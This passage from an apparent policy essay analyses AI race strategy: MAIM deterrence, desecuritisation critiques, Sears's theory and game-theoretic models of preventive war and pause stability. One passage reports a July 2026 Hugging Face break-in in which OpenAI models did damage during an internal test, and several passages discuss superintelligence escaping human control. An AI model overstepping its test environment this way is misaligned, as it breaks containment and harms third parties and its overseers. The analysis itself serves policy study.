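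Mueller notes that these approaches can interfere with each other. A state cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed as a gesture of trust. He recommends starting with measures that cause little conflict, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace an attack to its source. He also advises American officials not to exaggerate the military value of AGI, though AI companies have a commercial reason to do so. He adds that Beijing may not want to attack at all, a possibility that MAIM's supporters tend to neglect. It might let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy what they had learned and try to make better use of it.

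### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller developed the protective approach further in 2026 with their AGI Rideout strategy, inspired by the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry able to withstand disruption, and to prepare defences against new weapons that a rival might develop with AI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever the result of the race, and to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible afterwards. It would neither win the race nor slow it down. If it worked, a president who received an uncertain report of a Chinese breakthrough could safely wait for a better one.

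Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing go further and formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He doubts that either would trust the promise by itself, so he adds three other elements:

- better intelligence on AI progress and on who is responsible for an attack;
- enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind;
- a broad effort to help society withstand cyberattacks, engineered diseases and failures of control.

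He calls the result Resilient Equilibrium. It depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to test new discoveries and factories would have to make new weapons, so no country would gain complete dominance all at once. He finds that leaders in both countries currently behave as though this were true, but admits that they might not stay calm if a single, decisive threshold appeared.

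Supporters of MAIM expect a recursion to create such a threshold. Yudkowsky would instead object that no amount of spare capacity would protect a country from a superintelligence that had escaped human control. Mazarr expects loss of control to cause a series of separate incidents, some very serious, that a country could prepare for.

The two strategies also require opposite treatment of data centres. Mazarr would disperse, hide and fortify them so that nobody could gain by attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja would see heavy fortification, combined with a refusal to negotiate or allow inspections, as confirmation that a rival was preparing to seize power. If Chinese leaders shared that view, an American programme to fortify data centres could lead them to attack before it was finished.

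## The case against treating AI as a national security emergency

Racing to build advanced AI, banning it by force and deterring it with sabotage all require governments to treat the technology as a matter of survival. Some critics think this is dangerous because they expect officials who see AI as a national emergency to give up regulation at home and agreements abroad for fear of falling behind. Many of these critics favour desecuritisation, which for AI would mean handling it through ordinary legislation, regulators and diplomacy.

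### Sears's theory of failure

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, tried to explain why governments so often fail to act on dangers that threaten everyone. In his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, he argued that the great powers together decide whether the world acts, because no world authority can act for humanity. He had earlier defined a great power as a state able to destroy humanity, and counted three: the United States, Russia and China.

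According to Sears, the claim that a new technology endangers humanity competes with the claim that a rival endangers the nation. Much the same evidence supports both, since an enemy might own a weapon that could end civilisation. Once leaders fear the rival more than the technology, they build the technology, which gives the rival more reason to fear them.

The atomic bomb is his clearest example. After 1945, leading scientists and many politicians wanted an international body to control atomic energy. But the United States and the Soviet Union each came to fear the other's bomb more than bombs in general, and talks on the American Baruch Plan failed. Dangerous technologies can also become harder to give up once states rely on them. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) traces this process in the history of the bomb.

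Sears thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups influenced the government, and what leaders believed about the threat. All three factors are unfavourable in the case of AI. China is catching up, companies and defence bodies have easy access to officials, and Trump has dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

### How well his cases fit

Sears considered ten issues that somebody with a reasonable claim to authority had presented as a threat to all humanity. He judged that the great powers had at least partly agreed on extraordinary action against nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the hole in the ozone layer. They had not done so on international control of atomic energy, the abolition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, the loss of species, or AI. He studied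 three of the ten in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

Haydn Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to his colleague, questions whether the convention should count as a success, given how extensively the Soviet Union cheated. He also suggests a case that Sears left out, the superpowers' agreement to limit defences against ballistic missiles. The omission matters because that agreement was a success between bitter rivals. Nuclear proliferation is also a loose fit. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries could keep their bombs while everyone else was meant to go without, so those five could support it for purely national reasons.

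Sears's definition of failure is also a problem. Sears counted a case as a failure when states did too little to reduce the danger, so failure leaves humanity less safe by definition. The claim that talk of national security causes the failure needs evidence, and three detailed cases, one of them unfinished, can't establish it. Rivalry may produce both the talk and the failure. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer a different explanation based on nuclear weapons and climate change. They find that policymakers tend to "eternalize" global threats, or treat them as permanent. If they are right, campaigners need to convince leaders that the danger is close, and changing who is said to be in danger will not be enough.

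Sears compared fear for the nation with fear for humanity, but he did not compare either with treating a danger as ordinary business. He wanted a new kind of security policy centred on humanity. His work therefore supports a worldwide ban on superintelligence more than it supports desecuritisation.

### The theory applied to Aschenbrenner

Soon after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* appeared in 2024, a critic used Sears's theory to criticise it. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". "Existential" appeared seven times, three times about a race with China and only once clearly about the danger AI poses to everyone. The critic argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to predict.

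Aschenbrenner expected AGI to need enormous investment. The critic thought governments would invest that much only if they believed the nation's survival was at stake. Without that belief, AGI might take much longer, and countries would give up little by pausing because they would not yet have decided to fund it. Private investors have since paid for most of the growth, which weakens this part of the argument.

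The critic also doubted that a country would use its lead to be careful. The Manhattan Project continued after American officials learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and in the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap" although they were ahead. An agency created to win a race may keep believing it is in one even when it has no close rival. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's safety argument, which depends on officials slowing down when their advantage is greatest.

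Word counts can show what a writer emphasises, but they are weak evidence of the writing's effect on governments. The United States had restricted chip sales to China almost two years before Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", and Congress has not created the programme he wanted.

His defenders can reply that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that scholars of international relations since Thucydides have seen shifts in power as a cause of war. China would have reason to worry about an American lead in AI even if no American official had used the word "security". Knowing that the danger is shared might not end the rivalry either. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that rational leaders might prefer a 10 per cent chance of human extinction to a 99 per cent chance of losing a war.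 Both works nevertheless treat an AI race as a danger to everyone in it, so one can accept that the rivalry is real without supporting a race.

The Cold War suggests that rhetoric has limited influence on arms control. The superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention while thousands of their nuclear missiles were aimed at each other, so rivalry alone does not prevent agreement. But biological weapons were of doubtful use to countries that already had nuclear weapons, which were too useful to give up. If leaders come to see AI as being as useful as nuclear weapons, appeals to common humanity are unlikely to change their minds.

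### Whether the security frame blocks regulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) whether giving up regulation would help a country win an AI race, leaving aside whether there is one. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as winning first and tidying up later.

Abiri has plenty of evidence that politicians and companies make this argument. Senator Ted Cruz said America would beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. OpenAI told the government that state laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Abiri finds a narrower version of the argument in Beijing, where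 officials dropped a general licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept the political controls on content.

For the sacrifice to make sense, he argues, three things must be true:

- a burst of speed must produce a lasting lead;
- regulation must slow developers enough to matter;
- the security gained by being first must exceed the new dangers created by moving fast.

Abiri's best evidence is that the American lead over China has shrunk. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion of private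 investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to cheaper training, openly released models, and researchers who take their knowledge with them when they change employers.

These figures probably exaggerate how close the two countries were, because strong models all score near the top of an old test. But the American lead is still only months, which supports Abiri. Aschenbrenner would answer that a few months could decide everything once AI begins to improve itself, and past leads can't show whether he is right. Abiri accepts that a short lead might justify the sacrifice if it brought a decisive advantage.

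His evidence for the second condition is weaker. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which seem to have had little effect on competitiveness. But carmakers had years to adapt to emissions standards, and a three-month delay would have mattered little to them. The same delay could use up most of an AI laboratory's lead.

Abiri tests the third condition over three periods. In the short term, he expects weaker rules to make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. Later, models could guide small groups through making biological weapons, with nobody required to screen DNA orders or test the models beforehand. In the long run, competing governments could deploy AGI that they cannot control. Each danger would also threaten the country that won the race, so winning could still leave it less safe.

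Washington's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026 complicate his thesis, because treating AI as a security issue led to more control of companies rather than less. But so few rules were published that a company could not easily know in advance what would be allowed. Biden's reporting requirement, which also rested on national security, at least set a public threshold.

### Lower standards and misplaced controls

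Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race has lowered the standard of safety people expect from AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the industry. They compare AI with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr helped establish formal risk limits during the Cold War. Starr had worked on the atomic bomb and had no doubts about the rivalry with Moscow, but he still proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that engineers should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept.

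Modern safety standards are similarly exact. At the strictest level in common use, a protective system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies instead promise to prevent "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what probability of catastrophe they would accept, or exactly what would count as one. Khlaaf and Myers West think such promises give military buyers false confidence. They cite Task Force Lima, a Defense Department group that tested the general capabilities of generative AI models rather than their safety for particular military tasks. The department then set up a new office for rapid experiments, although the Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

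One task force does not show that fear of China caused the lower standards, since haste and commercial pressure could have had the same effect. Starr's example shows that a country can set strict limits during an arms race, but he was writing about civilian power stations. At Hanford, where the government made plutonium for bombs, managers released radioactive waste into the Columbia River for decades and kept much of it secret. Hanford supports the warning about emergencies better than Starr's example does.

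In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), the Berkeley researchers Gupta and Reddie argue that Washington wrongly treats the computing power used to train an AI model as a measure of its danger, because chips are easy to count and license. Some military AI systems need far less computing power than export controls restrict. Ukrainian forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, running on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. A system trained on a Chinese dataset called *Zhousidun* can pick out radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

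Gupta and Reddie also blame vague aims for unstable policy. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued worldwide limits on the export of advanced chips and models. Four months later, under a new president, it announced plans to withdraw them, citing the burden on industry and the harm to diplomacy. Because the department had never defined the misuse it wanted to prevent, it didn't have to show that the danger had passed before dropping the limits. Gupta and Reddie would define a weaponised system by the harm it can do or the harm someone intends to do with it, and test models against that definition.

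Their examples are convincing for drones and targeting. They apply less to a pause, because its supporters fear systems far more capable than today's, and training those systems would probably still require huge data centres. A government could reasonably count chips to prevent superintelligence and use other rules for military software.

### Ordinary risk management and normal technology

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish between treating AI as a threat and as a risk. A threat comes from an actor, usually a foreign one, and calls for defence, while a risk comes from conditions that officials can monitor and improve but may never remove, as with floods. They found both approaches in official American texts. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which mentioned China 696 times, about 11 per cent of the passages they coded concerned military matters and 3 per cent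 regulation. In Biden's 2023 order, about 2 per cent concerned military matters and 20 per cent regulation.

They prefer the second approach because governments can share methods of managing risk without naming each other as enemies, and they hope that AI will eventually become part of conventional policy. They acknowledge that permanent risk management can leave people with a vague, constant sense of insecurity and make surveillance routine. It also depends on some trust between governments, which is scarce.

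Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, provided a technical basis for desecuritisation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They argue that laboratories may invent quickly, but hospitals, banks and armies adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm, which gives regulators time to act. They want governments to make society more resilient, and they oppose drastic attempts to restrict AI to a few trusted actors because this would concentrate power.

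The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 challenges this view. OpenAI's models did the damage during an internal test, so slow adoption protected nobody. Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws raises a similar problem, since a hostile user of such a model would not wait for banks and hospitals to adopt it. The break-in also makes it harder to agree with Khlaaf and Myers West that fears about AI acting on its own are speculative.

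However, the incident is not a good argument for emergency powers. Hugging Face contained the intrusion with ordinary security work. Rules requiring secure test environments, outside inspection and prompt reporting might have helped, and other dangerous industries already have similar rules. AI looks less like a normal technology than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested, but normal regulation can still do much to reduce its risks.

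That judgement could change if AI advances too quickly for ordinary legislation. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. If AI systems begin to design their successors within months, as "Pacing the Frontier" warned they might, laws made at that pace would cover models no longer in use. Governments could prepare by passing laws now that define when a regulator may halt a training run, for how long, and who can overrule it. These laws would give officials some of the speed of emergency powers while keeping them answerable to courts and legislators.

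### The dilemma for advocates of a pause

People who want a worldwide pause would find it hard to argue for one without calling AI an emergency. They are asking governments to give up a technology that could bring wealth and military strength, and to let foreigners inspect their data centres. Milder appeals have so far led to institutes, declarations and reporting duties. The break-in and the July statement also show that a frightening event can win attention without leading to a pause.

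Campaigners who speak for humanity risk giving great power to whoever claims to protect it. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that "humanity" can become a cover for the interests of dominant states, and that a permanent search for catastrophic risks could justify surveillance everywhere. MIRI's draft treaty is open to this objection because it would let the United States and China alone run its council at first. A country that the two bombed for breaking the rules might see little difference between defending humanity and rule by two great powers.

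More officials will listen to campaigners who speak of danger to the nation, but the campaigners may lose control of the issue. That happened to the atomic scientists who had urged Washington to build a bomb before Germany did. Several later argued for restraint and found they had little influence over what the government did with the bomb.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give a more hopeful example. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on national security grounds, partly because the research might help other countries acquire such weapons, and the international ban followed. National fear can therefore be a first step towards a common rule, though it worked in that case because American officials thought they were giving up very little.

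Campaigners for a pause have to tell officials that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten everyone. Presenting the danger as a machine that nobody controls, rather than as a Chinese lead, makes it easier for both governments to share the fear, but it does not remove the temptation to race. A president who becomes convinced that superintelligence could overwhelm the United States may conclude either that nobody should build it or that China must not build it first. The president would need Beijing's agreement to act on the first conclusion, but not the second.

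## When the fear of falling behind makes an attack rational

A government that has decided its rival must not build superintelligence first might still prefer a deal to a war. Fighting destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so some settlement would usually leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was that leaders bluff and hide their strength, so each side misjudges the other. Another was the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

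### A promise the stronger state would break

Suppose two states dispute a territory that is worth 1 to its holder in each of two periods. (The numbers here and below are illustrations, not estimates.) One state is declining, and its probability of winning a war falls from 0.8 now to 0.2 later. Fighting reduces its payoff by 0.2, and the winner keeps the territory from then on. If the declining state attacks now, its expected payoff is 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4.

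In the first period, the rising state can offer the declining state at most the whole territory, which is worth 1. In the second period, the declining state could expect 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 from a war, so the rising state has no reason to offer it anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0 = 1 to the declining state, which is less than war is worth, so it attacks.

If the rising state bears the same cost, it can expect only 2 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 from the war. Suppose it offered the declining state the whole territory now and half of it later. The declining state would get 1.5 and the rising state 0.5, so both would do better than by fighting. But the declining state turns the offer down because it knows that it could not enforce the promise of half the territory later. War can therefore break out even though neither state has misunderstood anything or wants a war for its own sake.

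The declining state expects 1.6 from fighting before costs, so it would not attack if war cost more than 0.6. A smaller decline would also prevent the attack. If the state's chance of winning fell only to 0.7, it could still get 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 in the second period by threatening to fight. Peace would then yield 1.5, which is more than the 1.4 it expects from war. The risk of war therefore depends partly on whether AI advances in one sudden jump or many small steps, which is disputed.

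In this example, the losses from war are a share of the value of what the two sides are fighting over. The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed the value of any market or border. But a government that expects to lose its independence puts a much higher value on what is at stake, so the same losses are a smaller share of it.

### Making restraint believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the commitment problem to AI from the perspective of the country that expects to win the race. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not destroy them as independent states, even if AI gave it the power to do so.

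In the model, the leading country is either restrained or aggressive, and only its own government knows which. The rival must decide whether to attack before the leader has advanced AI. It considers a preventive war bad and domination worse. Given these payoffs, a rival that has not been reassured attacks if the chance that the leader is aggressive, multiplied by the loss from domination, exceeds the loss from war. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival attacks once it puts that chance above 10 per cent.

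Reassurance is difficult in this model. A public promise works only if the leading state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. The rival learns nothing from money spent in advance to show good intentions, because an aggressive government would gladly pay the same sum for a chance to dominate. Patell and Guest add that a country made enormously rich by AI might not care about penalties that seem heavy today. Its intentions could also change, since a peaceful president may have an aggressive successor, or may be tempted once domination becomes possible.

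Some proposals would take the decision to attack first out of the leader's hands. Engineers might build weapons that work only after an attack on their owner, or a switch that cuts the power to military data centres if their owner strikes first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically if a party reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a rival would have to inspect any such device, and the owner might secretly build other weapons that lack it.

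Patell and Guest are more hopeful when they relax their assumptions. A real government may doubt that AI can bring lasting dominance, that the United States will get there first, or that Americans would want to crush it, and it may expect to catch up. If its fears barely justify an attack, a modest improvement in trust could prevent one. Hendrycks and Khoja declare that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering whether a government could earn that trust.

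### Attacking without proof

In the territorial example, both states can see the power shift coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, consider what happens when one of them cannot. They argue that most large, rapid shifts come from military programmes that a state chooses to begin, rather than from economic growth. If rivals could see every such programme, there would be peace, because no state would start one knowing that it would be attacked for doing so. A state that can hide its programme may try to finish the weapon before its rivals find out. The rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the programme exists.

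AI only partly fits this model. Rivals can see a data centre more easily than the research inside it, and most of the investment comes from private companies seeking profit. A government warned to stop would have to halt a large commercial industry, so the threat of attack may deter it less than in the model.

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe add the passage of time in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, one state tries to build a nuclear weapon while a second state imperfectly observes its efforts and progress. The second state has a reason to wait, since the programme may fail by itself, making an early attack unnecessary. But if it waits too long, the first state may finish the weapon before it acts.

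A government that suspects a breach of a pause has to make the same kind of decision. In simplified form, it should strike if

b × s × L > C

where b is how likely it thinks the breach is, s is the chance that a strike would stop the forbidden work, L is the loss it fears if the work continues, and C is the expected cost of striking. Suppose b is 0.5, s is 0.4, and a strike carries a 5 per cent chance of a war that would cost 100. C is then 5. If the government fears a loss of 10, striking is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is less than 5, so it holds back. If it fears a loss of 100, striking is worth 20, so it attacks. Nothing has changed except the size of the loss it fears.

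| Loss feared (L) | Value of striking | Expected cost (C) | Decision | Belief in a breach needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 | No strike | Even certainty is not enough |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | Undecided | More than 50% |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | Strike | More than 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5 | Strike | More than 1.25% |

Securitisation raises L, and the last column shows its most worrying effect. A government that fears a loss of 10 would not attack even if it were certain of a breach. At 100, it would attack on little more than a one-in-eight suspicion, so it would often be wrong. At 1,000, with an even chance of a breach, it would attack even if doing so were certain to start a war, because the expected benefit of attacking (200) would still exceed the cost of the war (100). Yudkowsky's willingness to risk a nuclear exchange follows from the same arithmetic, with extinction as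 the loss.

More effective weapons also reduce the proof a government needs before it attacks, because they raise s, the chance that a strike succeeds. RAND's AGI Rideout strategy would have the opposite effect by making AI projects harder to disrupt. If a strike on a well-protected project had less than a 10 per cent chance of success, the government that fears a loss of 100 would hold back at the same level of suspicion.

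This calculation makes a strike look better than it is. It compares attacking only with doing nothing, although the government could also demand an inspection and learn more. It also assumes that a successful strike removes the whole danger. A strike that delays the work by a year may only postpone the loss, and the other side may hide its next project better.

### When both sides fear the same loss

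China would gain from Chinese dominance, so it does not share the American fear of it. But an uncontrollable superintelligence would threaten Chinese leaders too, and if they believed this, they would have their own reason to stop, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that leaders who fear losing a race to superintelligence should also fear losing control of it. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces. They reason that a system this powerful could also destroy the country that built it, if that country lost control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

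Two governments would fight over a pause, then, only if they held different beliefs or distrusted each other. Even if both expect disaster, each may suspect that the other will keep developing AI in secret.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a comparison with nuclear weapons to explain why a shared danger may not be enough. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives. It strikes first only if the prize is worth more than

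V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where D is the damage from retaliation, π is the chance of disarming the enemy before it can retaliate, and I is the cost of acting. If π is 0.5 and I is negligible, the prize has to be worth more than D. When D grows tenfold, so does the prize needed to justify a strike.

In the same model's AGI race, waiting does not make a country safer, because its rival may deploy a dangerous system anyway. The severity of the disaster, D, therefore does not affect the country's decision. Even if its leaders came to believe the disaster would be ten times worse, they would have no more reason to hold back.

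The result depends on one country's restraint having no effect on the risk. That may be true if its rival is determined to continue, but it is false if the rival would also stop. Each government has to judge which kind of rival it faces.

### What makes cooperation stable

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines this problem in a simple model of a race between two countries. Each country chooses between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by spending less on safety. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff of B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to x, which is below a half. Both suffer the same damage if either accelerates.

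A country facing a careful rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating, but it is better off doing so only if this gain is larger than the shared damage. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the damage is 1 and when it is 3.

| Damage | The country's choice | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Careful | 6 | 3 |
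| 1 | Accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Careful | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

If the damage is 1, the country does better by accelerating no matter what its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both accelerate and each ends up with 5, although both could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a pause would collapse because each side would want to break it.

With a damage of 3, a country does best to be careful as long as its rival is careful too, so neither side has a reason to break a pause that both are keeping. But if a country believes its rival is accelerating, it will still accelerate, because it would suffer the damage anyway and might as well try to be first. Economists call this a coordination game. Greater fear of AI makes a pause possible in this model, but each side also needs good evidence that the other is keeping it. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation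 would require ways to share information and verify commitments.

In the repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until one of them builds AGI, so the income they earn from AI in the meantime also matters. A pause becomes harder to keep as AGI approaches. Suppose the damage is 1 and the other numbers stay the same. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, a pause holds when careful development earns each country at least about 0.11 more per round than it could earn by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, careful development has to earn at least 1 more.

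That conclusion reverses if the damage is greater than the gain from accelerating. As AGI gets closer, the damage then weighs more heavily and a pause becomes easier to keep. Shorter forecasts can therefore push governments towards either a race or a pause, depending on how dangerous they think AGI is. The income condition may also be hard to meet, since investors have so far tended to reward companies for moving quickly. Careful development might earn more if customers avoided unreliable systems, or if regulators punished companies for releasing them.

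In the repeated game, countries can also agree to develop AI carefully until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. This threat of punishment works best when AGI seems distant and careful development benefits them more than racing in the meantime. It is weaker if AGI could arrive before the punishment begins, or if neither country can detect the other's cheating.

Philip Root reached gloomier results in the later RAND study that begins with mutual sabotage. He added powerful new weapons that might follow from AGI, then repeated rounds, then the option of striking first. Each addition made competition more intense and the situation less stable. He found conditions that could support cooperation only when he included risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and loss of control. Repetition can help in the model by Abraham and colleagues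 but makes matters worse in Root's, so long experience of each other may not keep the two powers at peace.

Both studies point to shared danger as the best basis for a pause. But Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries see the benefits and risks the same way, which they list as a limitation of their model. The model also gives neither country the option to attack, so it can explain how a pause might collapse but not whether the country that kept to it would then go to war.

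### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, address that decision directly. They developed a set of variables that raise or lower the pressure for a preventive war, and used three scenarios to consider how the pressure might turn into one. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the variables from a later version of the study:

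- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
- how well an attack or other preventive step would work;
- what it would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and expect both to come quickly and last. It falls if AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, because a country that is behind would have time to catch up. Burdette and Demelash, like Mazarr, would reduce the danger further by spreading out and strengthening data centres.

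They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Leaders would attack only if they believed both that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and that they could prevent this by force without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. A country that held only the first belief would be desperate but would have no good military option.

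*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives further reasons to expect restraint. Officials with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine either the United States or China fighting a nuclear power over work that appears harmless. Yet American leaders risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Leaders might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if they could see its AI systems rapidly improving themselves. A single dramatic breakthrough could also end officials' disbelief.

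Misjudgement could make war more likely than a comparison of expected losses suggests. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is stronger. Hackers may also have secretly damaged one side's defences. Both governments could then enter a war expecting to win, which is the other cause of war that Fearon identified.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. The strike calculation suggests a possible reason. A country that already has AGI knows what it can do, so it no longer has to guess how much it would lose if a rival caught up. Its new weapons may also make an attack more likely to succeed and retaliation less damaging. A country that is behind has to act on a forecast, against a rival that may already be stronger. The main evidence against this finding is that the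 United States lost its nuclear monopoly without launching such an attack.

This finding makes the period after a breakthrough more relevant to a pause. A country with AGI might use force to stop everyone else's work while continuing its own. A pause that began before anyone had AGI would prevent the monopoly that such a war would be meant to preserve, but a country close to AGI would have the most to lose by agreeing to it.

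The retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers preventive attacks as well as wars. A government might sabotage a data centre or bomb a single site without intending to go further. Even if the probability of war is low, the probability of such limited attacks could be higher, and any of them could escalate.

Experts disagree widely about the overall risk. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of the range and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. According to *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract of a study of preventive action, uncertainty about AGI could strengthen the pressure to attack but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks.

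The commitment problem can explain when an attack becomes tempting, but not how likely a particular government is to attack. *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, a doctoral dissertation from Vanderbilt University, observes that countries often rise and fall without going to war. Erik Gartzke made a more general criticism in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), a reply to Fearon, arguing that the conditions scholars use to explain a war must also exist between states that do not fight. If leaders could reliably identify the cases that would end in war, they would change their behaviour and avoid it.

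Clark concludes from the study by Burdette and Demelash that leaders who understand how powerful AI may become are better able to prepare for it, but also more likely to consider attacking a rival. Keeping leaders ignorant would be reckless, and they would learn anyway once the technology had visible effects. The race models suggest it would be safer to explain both the military advantage and the danger of losing control to leaders in Washington and Beijing at about the same time, so that neither government is the only one afraid.

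## Whether advanced AI would outweigh nuclear deterrence, and what leaders believe

How much a nuclear-armed government should fear a rival's AGI depends largely on whether its own weapons would still protect it. James Fearon, who had explained how shifts in power can cause wars, concluded in a 2025 essay for the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would probably not let one state conquer another that had well-protected nuclear forces. He used "AGI" to cover everything from current models to superintelligence. If he is right, leaders have less reason to race than Aschenbrenner supposes, and much less reason to bomb a rival's data centres.

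### Why a richer state still could not invade

Fearon draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A weak state can therefore deter a strong one if some of the weak state's weapons would survive an attack. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny by comparison. It would be almost helpless against either country without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. The United States has a far larger arsenal, yet it has not made Kim Jong Un give up his weapons.

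The same reasoning applies to economic growth. A country with a larger economy could once pay for a larger army and overrun a smaller country. AGI might make the United States several times richer than China, but invading China would be no safer than it is today.

Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches and nuclear crises to auctions. A strong wrestler can beat an opponent who cares more about winning. In a nuclear crisis, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more may win. A confrontation over an AI pause would probably work like an auction too. A coalition that wanted to stop a Chinese training run would have to care more about stopping it than China cared about defending its own territory, and convince Beijing that it did.

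### Why a disarming strike would remain a gamble

A state could escape this situation if it could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy used them. It would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, and hit them all at almost the same moment. Fearon accepts that AGI might be extremely good at combining sensor data. But thousands of machines and people would still have to perform as planned, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy.

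An attacker very likely to destroy any given weapon might still fail to destroy a whole arsenal. If it has a chance p of destroying each weapon, and the results are independent, its chance of destroying all n weapons is pⁿ. In this table, 50 weapons is roughly North Korea's arsenal and 600 roughly China's in 2025. The success rates are illustrative.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 50 | Chance of destroying all 600 |
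|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | Almost none |
| 99% | 61% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 55% |

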